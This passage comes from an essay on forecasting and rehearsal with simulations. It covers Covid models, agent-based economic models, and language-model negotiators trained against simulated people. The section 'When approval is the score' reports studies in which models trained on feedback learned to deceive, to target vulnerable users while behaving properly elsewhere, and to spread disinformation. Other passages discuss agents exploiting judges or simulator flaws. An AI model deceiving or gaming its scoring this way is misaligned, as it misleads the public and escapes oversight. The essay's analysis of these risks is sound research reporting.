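Rice and colleagues found that the model could track British deaths well with an R₀ of about 3 to 3.5 and an earlier start to the epidemic. In the modellers' defence, they fairly note that nobody had these values in early March. But that also means the good fit came after the event, and they acknowledge that the model might have fitted the deaths equally well with changes to other inputs.

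### What 940 inputs do to a prediction

CovidSim, the public version of the Imperial model, has 940 inputs. Many don't apply to Covid-19, but a modeller has to guess many of the rest. To see how much the guesses matter, researchers worked with the Imperial team to pick 60 inputs, narrowed them to the 19 that affected the results most, and gave each one a plausible range instead of a single value. They then ran the model 3,000 times for each of two scenarios.

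In the scenario for which Report 9 had predicted 8,700 deaths, the runs averaged almost twice that number, and some predicted five or six times as many. The inputs typically varied by about 20% of their average and the predicted deaths by 61% of theirs, so the model tripled the uncertainty. In the other scenario, which had looser control of the virus, the model doubled the uncertainty. Even these wide ranges did not include the number of deaths Britain later recorded. Uncertain inputs therefore explain only part of the error, and the rest must have come from the scenario or the structure of the model.

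Three of the 19 inputs accounted for half to two thirds of the variation: the delay between catching the virus and becoming infectious, how much social distancing reduces contacts, and how soon the sick isolate. The last two concern human behaviour, which the user of this model has to enter as an assumption. Ferguson and colleagues assumed, for example, that 70% of people with symptoms would isolate and that half of all households would comply with quarantine. A ministry would be doing the same if it entered the share of drivers who will accept its tax, and modelling roads and petrol stations in detail would not make up for a bad guess.

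Rice and colleagues report that, with the inputs held fixed, chance shifted the date of the national peak by about five days between runs. But the timing of an outbreak in a single town was uncertain by months, and different towns had outbreaks in different runs. A simulation of roadblocks might likewise give a fairly stable national total but very little information about which roundabouts protesters will occupy.

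### The forecast hubs

The best record of real forecasts comes from the US Covid-19 Forecast Hub, which collected predictions every week from universities, companies and individuals. Teams had to submit before the outcome was known, so leakage was impossible. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared 28 models' forecasts of weekly deaths from April 2020 to October 2021. Most of the entries were not agent-based, and many tracked how many people were infected but not who they were, but they still show how predictable an epidemic is.

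The baseline predicted that next week's deaths would equal last week's, with a range based on past changes. Cramer and colleagues used a score that penalises ranges for being too wide and for missing the true number. On this score, 18 of the 28 entries beat the baseline, and the best had 39% less error than the baseline. More data didn't guarantee success. Only four of the seven best individual models used information beyond cases, hospital admissions and deaths, such as people's movements.

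Accuracy fell quickly as forecasts extended further ahead. Forecasts four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than forecasts one week ahead. The two teams that regularly forecast 20 weeks ahead for all 50 states had errors about three to four times as large as at one week. The models were still more useful at four weeks, when 19 beat the baseline, than at one week, when 11 did, because the baseline assumes that nothing will change and its accuracy fell even faster.

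Many modellers were far too confident. A 95% range should contain the true number 95% of the time, but the ranges from three entries did so less than 35% of the time. One of these entries had a smaller average error than the baseline, so a decent central estimate doesn't mean the stated uncertainty is right. For a planner choosing between a safe strategy and a risky one, the range may matter more than the estimate.

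The most accurate entry overall was the ensemble, which combined the other teams' forecasts. It was the single best forecast less often than any other model, yet it was the only one to rank in the top half more than three quarters of the time. Its 95% ranges contained the true number 90% of the time. The gain from combining m models with the same error variance σ² depends on the correlation ρ between their errors:

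variance of the average's error = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/m).

With 25 models, the typical error (the square root of this variance) falls by 28% if the correlation is 0.5, but by only 5% if it is 0.9. The hub's teams used different data and methods, which kept the correlation down. If a ministry tested its fuel tax on 25 simulated publics, all played by one language model, the correlation would probably be much closer to 0.9.

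Models generally predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling, and combining their forecasts into an ensemble did not fix this. During the waves in North Dakota and Florida, fewer than 80% of outcomes fell within the ensemble's 95% prediction intervals. Its worst four-week forecasts came in early December 2020, in the middle of the deadliest winter surge, when 15 of 26 other models did better. Cramer and colleagues caution against judging models only at such moments, because that would reward models that constantly predict a turning point.

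### Longer scenarios

A sister project, the US Covid-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, looked further ahead by asking several teams to model the same assumptions. *Redefining pandemic preparedness* reports that most rounds combined two uncertain factors, such as the speed of vaccination and the arrival of a new variant, and that projections covered 3 to 24 months. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) found that the scenarios stayed close to reality for 22 weeks on average before an unforeseen variant invalidated them. While the assumptions held, the combined projections were more reliable than any single model's, and their ranges were about the right width.

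This result is encouraging for rehearsal because it shows that several models given roughly correct assumptions can give useful projections for the next five months. The ministry would have to supply the assumptions, though, and a politician's surprise resignation could upset its scenarios as a new variant upset these epidemic scenarios.

### People who react to the death toll

During an epidemic, people stay at home as deaths rise, often before any government tells them to, and go out again as deaths fall. Only 7 of the 28 models in the Forecast Hub explicitly assumed that distancing or similar behaviour would change during the forecast period.

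A simple equation shows how much this matters. Suppose each infected person infects

R = R₀ · e^(−kd)

others, where d is the current number of deaths per day and k measures how strongly people react. While few people are immune, deaths keep rising until R falls to 1, which happens at d = ln(R₀)/k. With an R₀ of 2.4, the level depends on behaviour as follows.

| Reduction in infectious contacts for every 100 daily deaths | Level at which deaths stop rising |
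|---|---|
| 10% | about 830 a day |
| 20% | about 390 a day |

The same virus in the same country kills twice as many people a day in the first row, solely because people respond differently to the news. Because deaths follow infections by several weeks, people react late, so the epidemic overshoots this level and may then rise and fall in waves.

k can't be estimated from early data. When d is close to zero, e^(−kd) is close to 1 whatever the value of k, so a cautious population and a reckless one produce nearly the same curve until many people have died. The ministry would have the same problem, because years of calm after small fuel price rises would fit both a public that will grumble about the new tax and one that will block the motorways.

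In *Inherently high uncertainty in predicting the time evolution of epidemics*, Park, Kim and Lee (2021) added feedback of this kind to a standard epidemic model. A relatively small change in behaviour delayed the peak by up to 50%. Cramer and colleagues mention that a published forecast can also change what people do.

### Austria, person by person

Economists have long hoped that agent-based models would do better than their usual tools, which largely failed to predict the financial crisis of 2008. *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model* (Poledna, Miess and colleagues, 2023) is the most ambitious test so far. Its model has one agent for each of Austria's 8.9 million people and one for each firm, in 62 industries, along with public bodies and a bank. The model forecasts in quarterly steps.

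1. *Set the starting point.* National accounts, census data, and government and business statistics fix the agents' initial state, so the model reproduces the economy of the chosen quarter exactly.
2. *Form expectations.* Agents predict growth and inflation by extending recent trends with a simple formula.
3. *Act.* Firms and households follow rules of thumb. Households spend about 94% of their income on consumption, for example, and firms repay 5% of their debt each quarter.
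4. *Trade.* Buyers search for sellers and workers for jobs, and some fail to find what they want.
5. *Update the accounts.* Every payment leaves one agent's account and enters another's, and national output is the sum of what the agents produced.

The researchers ran the model 500 times from each of 39 starting quarters between 2010 and 2019 and averaged the results. They compared its forecasts with those of four standard models. An autoregression (AR) predicts a variable from its own last value. A vector autoregression (VAR) does the same for several variables at once, and an error-correction model (VECM) also uses long-run relationships between them. A DSGE model, the type most central banks use, assumes that households and firms plan optimally. The table gives typical percentage errors in forecasts of Austria's GDP, calculated from the published comparisons.

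| | One quarter ahead | One year ahead | Three years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-based model | 0.5 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| AR | 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| DSGE | 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| VECM | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| VAR | 0.5 | 1.8 | 5.8 |

Poledna and colleagues correctly conclude that their model can compete with the standard ones, an achievement for a method that many economists considered useless for forecasting. An earlier version of the paper, *Economic Forecasting with an Agent-Based Model* (Poledna, Miess and Hommes, 2020), said that the model significantly outperformed VAR and DSGE models in the long run. In the published version, the model's error after three years is roughly half the VAR's, but the difference is not statistically significant. A formula with a single variable forecasts GDP just as well as the model, which simulates almost nine million people.

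The test was also easier than real forecasting because the researchers used revised figures, while a forecaster at the time would have had rougher ones. The model relies on Austria's tables of trade between industries, which appear four to five years late.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models the true future values of exports, imports and government spending, and the agent-based model's error after three years fell from 3.0% to about 1.3%. Much of the error had therefore come from not knowing those values. A small country's economy depends heavily on events that a simulation of its people leaves out.

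The reason to use such a model is therefore its detail, since it can forecast individual industries and an autoregression of GDP can't. But the model describes people in less detail. Poledna and colleagues apply one average income tax rate to everybody, although Austrians with higher incomes pay higher rates. That simplification does little harm to a forecast of GDP, but it would make the model useless to a ministry that wants to know which households a fuel tax would hurt and whether a rebate would compensate them.

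### Canada, and Britain in 2020

The Bank of Canada relies mainly on two large models for its projections, and both have trouble representing differences between households or firms. Its researchers therefore built an agent-based model, described in *CANVAS* (2022). The model's firms set prices and quantities by simple rules within a network of suppliers, and its agents learn from experience. Its forecasts are competitive with those of a VAR and a DSGE model, a result similar to the one for Austria. The researchers offer it as a complement to the Bank's existing models.

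In spring 2020, early in the pandemic, Pichler and colleagues forecast that British GDP in the second quarter would be 21.5% below its level at the end of 2019. The actual fall was 22.1%. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (2024) lists this work among the cases in which agent-based forecasts have matched or beaten standard ones.

The model by Pichler and colleagues is a dynamic input-output model, which simulates industries rather than individual people. Such a model starts from a table of what every industry buys from every other. If a lockdown closes restaurants, breweries lose customers and then order less barley and glass. If a factory closes, its customers run down their stocks and may have to stop as well. Pichler and colleagues asked industry analysts which inputs each industry could manage without for a while, then traced how shortages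 spread from one industry to the next. The model's success is evidence that good data on who supplies whom improves predictions, but it covers only one unusual quarter, when governments had ordered much of the change.

The ministry could use the same approach, an input-output model, to estimate how empty the supermarkets would be a week into a hauliers' strike, but not to predict whether the hauliers would strike.

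### Many rules, one past

The forecasts that worked covered weeks or a few quarters and started from detailed measurements of the present. Most also relied on constraints that people can't change by changing their minds. An infected person becomes infectious after a few days, a brewery can't sell beer it hasn't brewed, and under the accounting rules in the Austrian model, one agent's spending has to be another's income. These constraints rule out most imaginable futures before modelers have to guess how people will behave.

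Without such constraints, a modeller can usually find rules that reproduce the past. Critics of agent-based economics have long complained that a model with enough adjustable parameters can match any pattern. Economists call this problem the "wilderness of bounded rationality", after a remark by Christopher Sims, because a modeller who gives up the single standard of perfect rationality has countless alternatives to choose from.

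Even a model with very few parameters can fit past data in several ways that lead to different predictions. Suppose a country of 67 million has recorded 40,000 deaths from a new virus. If the virus kills 1% of those it infects, 4 million people have had it, or 6% of the population. If it kills 0.5%, 8 million have had it, or 12%. Both rates fit the recorded deaths, but they imply different levels of immunity and therefore different second waves. Koenen, Balvert and colleagues (2021), in *Forecasting the spread of SARS-CoV-2 is inherently ambiguous*, varied four such assumptions in a simulation. Several combinations produced realistic numbers of deaths and intensive care patients but very different numbers of people infected or immune.

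For someone choosing a strategy, the same ambiguity affects the choice itself. Here are two rules for simulated French drivers:

- *Cost.* A driver joins a roadblock if the tax takes more than a certain share of their income.
- *Distrust.* A driver joins if they distrust the government and the tax gives them an occasion.

Either rule, with suitable numbers, can reproduce a calm summer followed by the protests of November 2018. A generous rebate ends the protests under the first rule but may achieve nothing under the second, since drivers who distrust the government won't believe the rebate is coming. Matching the past more closely would not show which rule is right, but an experiment that gives some drivers the rebate early might, because the two rules predict different results. Rules fitted to the past may also stop holding once the government changes its policy, an objection economists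 call the Lucas critique.

Modellers have two main defences. One is to keep the model small. *When the Best Pandemic Models are the Simplest* found that a model with extra transmission parameters produced outbreaks much like a simpler model's, but that reasonable changes to those parameters altered the results more than switching models did. The other is to take as many parameters as possible from measurements, instead of adjusting them until the output looks right, and then to test the model on data not used to build it. Poledna and colleagues did this, so their model's record is credible, though modest.

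### The field now, and what language models might add

Agent-based economics has grown well beyond its early stylised examples. Robert Axtell and Doyne Farmer, two of its pioneers, surveyed the field in the *Journal of Economic Literature* in 2025. According to *Design and Analysis of an Extreme-Scale, High-Performance, and Modular Agent-Based Simulation Platform* (2025), their survey includes work on stock markets, housing, banking rules and the risk of financial collapse. Di Domenico, Catalano and Riccetti (2025) apply the approach to Italy in *Scaling and forecasting in a data-driven agent-based model*.

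Supporters expect agent-based models to improve forecasts most in crises. Hommes and Poledna, in *Forecasting economic crises*, argue that solving a DSGE model usually means approximating it near a steady state, which removes the feedback loops that turn a bad quarter into a collapse. An agent-based model can keep those loops. The argument is plausible, but the Austrian test can't settle it because nothing like 2008 or 2020 happened between 2010 and 2019. Crises are rare, so evidence that a model predicts them will always be limited.

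Language models could in principle give these models a better account of how people decide. A generative agent might cut its spending because it has read about layoffs, whereas an agent following a fixed rule would spend 94% of its income regardless. So far there is little sign that this improves forecasts. In the two cleanest comparisons with a simple benchmark, simulated voters missed the margins in the 2026 Senate races by more than polling averages did, and the simulated Federal Reserve was slightly less accurate than a forecast of "no change" at meetings after its model's training cutoff. Language models may prove more useful for building simulations than for playing the people in them. *AgentEconomist* (2026) presents a system that turns an economist's informal idea into an experiment a computer can run.

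Repeating the 39 forecasts with a language model in place of the Austrian households' rules would not be a fair test, because the model's training data includes text about the 2010s. Epidemic forecasting offers a quicker way to test language-model agents. *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* describes shared software that has made new forecast hubs easier to set up. A team with such agents could submit weekly forecasts for 50 states at four horizons, and within a year it would have about 10,000 scored predictions to compare with those of much simpler models. Many of those predictions would be correlated, so they would amount to far fewer than 10,000 independent tests, but they would include several chances to see whether the agents stay at home before the rules require it.

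## Training a strategist against simulated people

Practising against a simulated union might be useful even if the simulation can't forecast real strikes. In this training, a program makes the decisions, receives a score and changes its behaviour to score higher next time.

### The learning loop with a language model as the opponent

The training loop resembles AlphaGo Zero's, with text in place of a board. Suppose the ministry trains a language model to negotiate the fuel tax with the hauliers' union. The state consists of the negotiator's instructions and the talks so far. The action is its next message, such as an offer to phase in the tax over two years. A second language model, playing the union, replies, and both messages become part of the next state. The union's prompt also contains private aims that the negotiator has to infer, such as the smallest rebate the union would accept.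 When the talks end, a judge scores the result.

The simulated union's reply determines what happens after the strategist's move, as the rules do in chess. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated person as the environment's transition function, the rule that turns a state and an action into the next state. Real people are erratic because they phrase things confusingly, skip steps and get annoyed. A language model playing a person is much more predictable, so a program that trains against it may encounter only a small part of what people do.

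The program can learn from its scores in two ways. One is to change the network's weights. Suh and colleagues do this with a method called GRPO, in which the program makes several attempts from the same starting point and becomes more likely to repeat those that beat the group's average. If four opening offers lead to scores of 3, 4, 5 and 8, the average is 5, so training makes the last offer more likely and the first two less likely. The other way is to leave the weights alone and put past results in the next prompt, as the planner in *LLM Economist* does. Its prompt lists the tax schedules that have done best so far and includes an instruction to try different rates before settling on the best. Without the instruction to settle, the planner reached 63% of the best achievable welfare instead of 85%.

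### Who keeps score, and which move gets the credit

Most of these systems use language models as judges. Sotopia, an environment for practising social skills, gives two characters private goals and lets them talk. A language model then rates how well each achieved its goal, for example 9 out of 10. *Sotopia-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) trained a model with 7 billion parameters on such conversations, which include negotiation, persuasion and collaboration.

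It is hard to tell from a single final score which remarks affected it. If a negotiation has 20 moves that contribute equally and independently to the result, each accounts for only 5% of the variation in the final score. AlphaGo Zero labels every position in a game with the final result, and over millions of games the misleading labels average out. Yu and colleagues similarly gave every remark its conversation's final score, but the agent got worse, with an average goal score of 5.61 out of 10, compared with 6.76 for a model that had only imitated GPT-4o's conversations.

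A better method was to have GPT-4o read each finished conversation and judge how much every remark had contributed. The reward for a remark is

r = G × A,

where G is the final score and A is the remark's contribution, from 0 to 1. If the talks with the union end with a score of 8, the question that uncovered its real worry might earn 8 and an empty courtesy 0. This raised the average to 7.21. It reached 7.81 when the reward also covered whether a remark maintained the relationship and whether it brought out new information. Hindsight was essential. When GPT-4o had to judge each remark without seeing the rest of the conversation, training brought no improvement at all.

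Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, looked forward instead. They trained an assistant to help simulated users with writing, programming and mathematics, and valued each possible reply by simulating what might follow:

value of a reply = average score of the whole conversation over its simulated continuations.

A clarifying question adds no text to the user's document, but it can still get a high value if the simulated user's answer leads to a better draft. Wu and colleagues simulated up to three further turns and found that two gave the best balance between benefit and computation. A strategist may need to simulate further ahead, since the effects of a fuel tax, for example, may take a year to appear, but each extra step can introduce another error.

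All this assumes that the judge's score measures what the ministry wants. A program can also learn to score well with a particular judge, so Suh and colleagues used different language models for training and for evaluation on a benchmark.

### Should the simulated people learn too?

Self-play relies on an opponent that keeps improving, which both helps and causes problems when the opponent represents real people. If the simulated union never changes, the negotiator may learn tricks that work only on that union. But if the union also trains for millions of games, it may bargain superbly yet behave nothing like the real union, whose leaders have been through perhaps a dozen major disputes.

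Suh et al. and Wu et al. kept their simulated users fixed. The Diplomacy programs were trained by letting every player improve while penalising moves that people would rarely make. This requires records of human play, which the ministry lacks.

### What the practice would cost

Payne's 21 simulated nuclear crises produced about 780,000 words of reasoning, or roughly 37,000 words per game. Playing 4.9 million games of that length, as many as AlphaGo Zero played in its three-day run, would produce about 180 billion words, or roughly 240 billion tokens at about four tokens for every three words. The table uses prices from late 2026.

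| Model | Price per million output tokens | Cost of 240 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.50 | $120,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, off-peak | $0.60 | $144,000 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $10 | $2.4 million |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $40 | $9.6 million |

The prices for Luna and Sol come from OpenAI's price list, and the price for Astra comes from the software developer Simon Willison. The DeepSeek price comes from Franzen's (2026) VentureBeat report on the model's launch.

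These figures cover only output text and leave out the cost of processing prompts, scoring the games and updating the strategist's weights. Even if these made the total ten times higher, practice with the most expensive model would cost less than half of the $200 million that Simile raised in 2026. A language model has also already learned how people negotiate from its training text, so it may need far fewer games than a program that begins with random moves.

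Simulating a whole public with 1,000 voters, each writing as much as one of Payne's two players, would cost 500 times as much, or between $60 million and $4.8 billion. The ministry would then need cheap models or short answers. For a dispute between a few parties, expense is a smaller barrier than getting a strategy that works on simulated people to work on real ones.

### Tax planners

The first well-known attempt to learn public policy this way, *The AI Economist* (2020) from the software company Salesforce, came before language models could play workers. It simulates four workers who gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for coins. The most skilled worker earns 22.2 coins per house and the least skilled 11.3. Each worker learns by trial and error to earn more for less effort. A planner sets the tax rates for seven income brackets in each of ten tax periods, and the game shares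 the revenue equally among the workers. The planner's score is equality multiplied by total income.

Training the workers and the planner at once is unstable, because every change in tax rates changes which work pays. The researchers therefore introduced taxes gradually and let the workers experience many random rates before the planner began to optimise. The workers learned to specialise and to avoid tax by alternating periods of high and low income.

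In this simulation, the planner scored 16% higher than a tax schedule based on a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which derives rates from the income distribution and how strongly earnings respond to taxation. In a revised version, *The AI Economist* (2021), Zheng, Trott and colleagues reported a 12% gain on the same kind of measure in one version of the game. They also tested the planner in a much simpler economy, where the formula is known to be optimal, and it found almost the same rates. This is good evidence that the learning method works, though it doesn't test whether the workers are realistic.

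The 2020 study also tried a learned schedule on real people, in groups of four who played a similar game online for money. The results depended on the measure:

- *Equality multiplied by total income.* In 51 games, the learned schedule did about as well as the Saez rates. It was significantly better only than having no taxes.
- *Welfare with more weight on poorer players.* In 60 further games, it did significantly better than the Saez rates, American federal rates and no taxes.

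The 16% advantage therefore didn't appear with people on the measure the planner had trained on, but the trial doesn't establish that moving from simulated workers to people eliminated it. The researchers gave people one fixed schedule instead of a planner that changed the rates during the game, and in simulation this schedule had only been competitive with the Saez rates. They had also removed trading, made movement effortless and divided the income thresholds by three, since people earned less than the simulated workers. Even so, it is encouraging that a plan learned entirely in simulation remained useful when people played.

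People also blocked one another's access to wood and stone, and sometimes trapped other players in corners, which the simulated workers had never learned to do. The lack of trading may partly explain this, because a player who can't sell to others loses less by shutting them out. Zheng and colleagues argue that their method escapes the Lucas critique because the simulated workers adapt to each new tax instead of repeating past behaviour, but this fully answers the critique only if the workers adapt as people would.

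*LLM Economist* replaces the trained workers with up to 100 characters played by a language model with 8 billion parameters. Its planner produced 93% more welfare than current American tax rates did in the same simulation, and a schedule found by systematically varying the rates produced 114% more. The planner did better when workers had more time to adapt between tax changes, reaching 62% of the best achievable welfare with 8 steps and 90% with 128. Real households may take years to adapt, and an elected government may not be able to wait that long.

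Part of the 93% reflects the language model's predictions about who would be satisfied with the taxes, because a simulated worker's welfare falls sharply whenever the model predicts dissatisfaction. One entrepreneur counted as satisfied because he would keep 68% of his next dollar, above his target of 65%. The planner is therefore rewarded for taxes that the model predicts entrepreneurs and teachers would accept. All these comparisons took place inside the simulation, so they don't measure the gain among real taxpayers.

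### Simulated negotiations and human raters

Human raters saw a smaller improvement in the Sotopia agent than GPT-4o did.

| Average goal score | GPT-4o's rating | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier method (Sotopia-π) | 6.84 | 5.41 |
| Trained on goals only | 7.21 | 5.80 |
| Trained on goals, relationships and information | 7.81 | 5.89 |

In total, the agent's score rose by 0.97 points in GPT-4o's ratings and by 0.48 in the human ratings. Most of the difference came from the last step, which added 0.60 points in GPT-4o's ratings and only 0.09 in the human ones. Yu and colleagues argue that the agent didn't just learn to exploit its judge or its partner, because it also improved with five different judges and five different partners. But these were all language models, which may share the same weaknesses. The human raters judged conversations between programs, so this study doesn't show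 how well the agent would negotiate with a person.

### From simulated users to real ones

Assistants for ordinary users provide the best evidence on transfer, because researchers can easily find people to try them. In *CollabLLM*, GPT-4o-mini played the users. In simulation, the trained assistant did 18.5% better on tasks than the best untrained version, and a language model rated it 46% more interactive. Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write documents with one of the assistants. People who used the trained one were 17.6% more satisfied and finished 10.4% faster than those who used the original model. Some of the gain clearly carried over to real people, but the measures differ too much to say how much.

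Suh and colleagues designed a stricter test. They trained copies of the same small assistant with the same judges and changed only the simulated users. These were played either by an ordinary language model told to play a user or by the same model after further training on real people's messages to ChatGPT. Then 283 people worked with two assistants side by side and chose the better reply at each turn.

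| | Score with role-played users (0–100) | Score with users trained on human data (0–100) | How often people preferred it to the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained assistant | 68.5 | 60.9 | |
| Assistant trained with role-played users | 88.5 | 72.9 | 51% |
| Assistant trained with users based on human data | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58% |

Practice with role-played users raised the assistant's score by 20 points in simulation but made no detectable difference with real people. If Suh and colleagues had tested both trained assistants only on role-played users, as earlier studies usually did, they would have concluded that the two were equally good. Testing an assistant on a simulator it didn't train with is an easy way to catch this problem before involving people, as the second column shows.

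It isn't clear why *CollabLLM* transferred when Suh and colleagues' role-played training did not, especially as both studies tested writing and the later one followed the earlier protocol. The assistants were built on different models, and people rated one assistant at a time in one study and compared two in the other. Scoring may also matter, because *CollabLLM* relied partly on real articles, correct solutions and tests of whether code worked, while Suh and colleagues relied entirely on language models' judgement. If scoring does matter, a strategist should transfer better when at least part of its score comes from outside the simulation.

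More detailed role-playing helped somewhat. On a benchmark of real users' requests, assistants did better when the simulated conversations began with a real person's message, and slightly better still when the simulated users had personas, such as an impatient one. But they lost to the assistant trained with users based on human data. Making the role-playing model larger didn't help significantly, whereas enlarging the model trained on human data from 14 to 32 billion parameters raised the win rate of the assistant trained with it from 68% to 75% against the untrained assistant. This suggests that better language models alone won't fix simulated people. The ministry would need transcripts of real negotiations with hauliers, which may not exist and are mostly private if they do.

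Long interactions were harder too. In conversations with simulated users based on human data, the gap between an assistant trained on such users and one trained on role-played users grew with every turn. These conversations had at most five user turns, but a tax dispute would have many more.

Other studies have compared simulated and real users directly. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) finds that simulated customer-service users were too wordy, too polite and too ready to tell the agent everything it needed to know. Agents solved 63.6% of real customers' problems but up to 77.8% of simulated customers' problems, so a company relying on the simulator with the highest success rate would underestimate how often its agent fails. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compares 24 simulators with real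 users in programming and writing. It finds a large gap between the simulated and real ranges of behaviour, which the researchers began to narrow by combining pairs of simulators with complementary strengths.

For the ministry, an overly cooperative simulated union is worse than a merely inaccurate one. A negotiator who has only practiced against unions that reveal their lowest acceptable rebate when asked will not have learned how to work it out when a union hides it.

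### When approval is the score

If the ministry scores its strategist by how many simulated voters approve, the strategist may learn to mislead them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models to win positive feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. Someone checking a random sample of conversations could easily miss the problem.

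El and Zou (2025) found a similar trade-off in *Moloch's Bargain* when they trained models to compete for simulated audiences. In elections, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation, and in sales, a 6.3% gain came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, even when the models were instructed to stay truthful. Both studies measured success on simulated people, who may be easier or harder to fool than real ones. Either way, a strategist trained like this would try to mislead the public, and a ministry that looked only at approval scores would see an improvement.

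### Facing a real opponent

The people in these trials wanted help with a document or were earning money under a fixed tax schedule, and none of them were trying to defeat the program. The Diplomacy programs did play against human opponents, but in a game with exact rules. A hauliers' union would study the ministry's offers and change its tactics in response, and none of the trials of tax planners or assistants tested a strategist against an opponent like that.

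The ministry could arrange such a test before using its negotiator in a real dispute. It could hire retired union officials to play the union and pay them a bonus for a good deal. Each would face either the negotiator trained on millions of simulated negotiations or the same language model without that training, and wouldn't be told which. Outside experts would then compare the agreements in pairs, using criteria fixed in advance. If the trained negotiator did better in 58% of pairs, the advantage that Suh and colleagues found for their best assistant, the ministry would need about 300 pairs, or 600 negotiations with real people, to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

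## How planners exploit errors in a simulator

Training rewards a program for whatever raises its score in the simulator, including moves that work only because the simulator is wrong. Ha and Schmidhuber ran into this problem in *World Models* (2018) with a scenario from the video game *Doom*. Monsters across a room shoot fireballs, which the player has to dodge. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100.

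The researchers recorded 10,000 games of random moves and trained a neural network on them to predict what happens next. They then trained the player entirely inside this learned simulator, or world model, before moving it to the real game. In early experiments, the player found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing. If a fireball started to form, the player could move so that it vanished. Neither trick works in the real game, because the network had only approximated the rules and couldn't even track the number of monsters. The player could also read the network's internal state, which made flaws easier to find.

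The network gives probabilities for what happens next, and a setting called temperature controls how random the simulated game is. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a player at each of five temperatures.

| Temperature | Score in the learned simulator | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

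Random moves score 210 points in the real game. At the lowest temperature, the simulated monsters never fired, so the player got a nearly perfect simulated score without learning to dodge. Raising the temperature added noise, which made the simulator's flaws harder to exploit, but too much noise made the simulated game too hard to learn from. The best player beat the public leaderboard's top score of 820 in the real game, so a flawed simulator can still train a strong player. But the researchers could identify that player only by testing all five in the real game. Choosing by simulated score, as a ministry rehearsing a fuel tax would have to, would have selected the worst one.

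### Why long plans go wrong

Suppose that, at each move in the simulated talks with the hauliers' union, there is a probability ε that the simulator gives a reply the real union wouldn't give. Such a reply affects its own move and every later one. In a plan of T moves, the expected number of moves affected is

T − [(1 − ε) + (1 − ε)² + … + (1 − ε)ᵀ] ≈ εT²/2, as long as εT is small.

With ε = 1%, a plan of 10 moves has about half a move affected on average, a plan of 20 has two, and a plan of 100 has 37. For short plans, doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of affected moves. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) proves a general result of this kind, that the gap between simulated and real scores can grow with the square of how far ahead the program looks.

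In practice ε isn't constant. Janner and colleagues found that a learned simulator became less accurate as the program's behaviour moved away from the behaviour in the training data, though more data slowed the decline. A planner looking for something better than past practice moves away from that data on purpose. A simulator's average accuracy on past negotiations may therefore overstate its accuracy on the plans the planner recommends.

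### The optimizer's curse

Even when a simulator's estimates are right on average, the plan with the highest estimate usually does worse than predicted, because overestimated plans are more likely to come out on top. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse.

The proof compares the chosen plan with the plan that is really best. The chosen plan's estimate is at least as high, because it was chosen, and its true value is at most as high. Its estimate therefore exceeds its true value by at least as much as the best plan's estimate does, and for the best plan that difference averages zero. If three plans are equally good, the chosen plan's true value falls short of its estimate by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the estimates. With ten equally good plans, the average shortfall is 1.54. The shortfall is smaller when the plans really differ. If each of three plans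 is two standard deviations better than the next, it averages 0.21, according to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, which replaced a figure of 0.05 in the original paper.

A planner may compare far more than ten plans. Suppose the plans' true values are normally distributed with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the simulator adds an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ to each.

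1. A plan's score is its true value plus the error, so the scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + σ²).
2. The highest of n scores lies m standard deviations above the average. A formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives m = 3.24 for 1,000 plans and 4.87 for a million. The winner therefore appears to be worth m√(1 + σ²).
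3. True values account for a share 1/(1 + σ²) of the variance in scores, and on average the same share of a high score is real. The winner is therefore worth m/√(1 + σ²).

| Simulator's error (σ) | Plans searched | Winner appears worth | Winner is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 10.3 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 15.4 | 1.5 |

With the poor simulator, searching a thousand times as many plans raises the winning plan's apparent value by about five points but its true value by only half a point. Reaching a true value of 2.3 would take more than a trillion plans if the error stayed at 3, but only a thousand if it were reduced to 1.

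In this example the highest-scoring plan is still the best choice, although the ministry should expect much less from it than the score suggests. That can change when the simulator judges some plans more accurately than others. Suppose a familiar rebate scores 2 with an error of 0.5, and a novel campaign scores 4 with an error of 3. Multiplying each score by the share that is real gives 1.6 for the rebate and 0.4 for the campaign, so the ministry should choose the rebate. Smith and Winkler recommend this kind of correction, which combines each estimate with prior beliefs about such plans. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, asks where those beliefs should come from. A ministry that has tried dozens of information campaigns could use their results.

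### Rare large errors and shared errors

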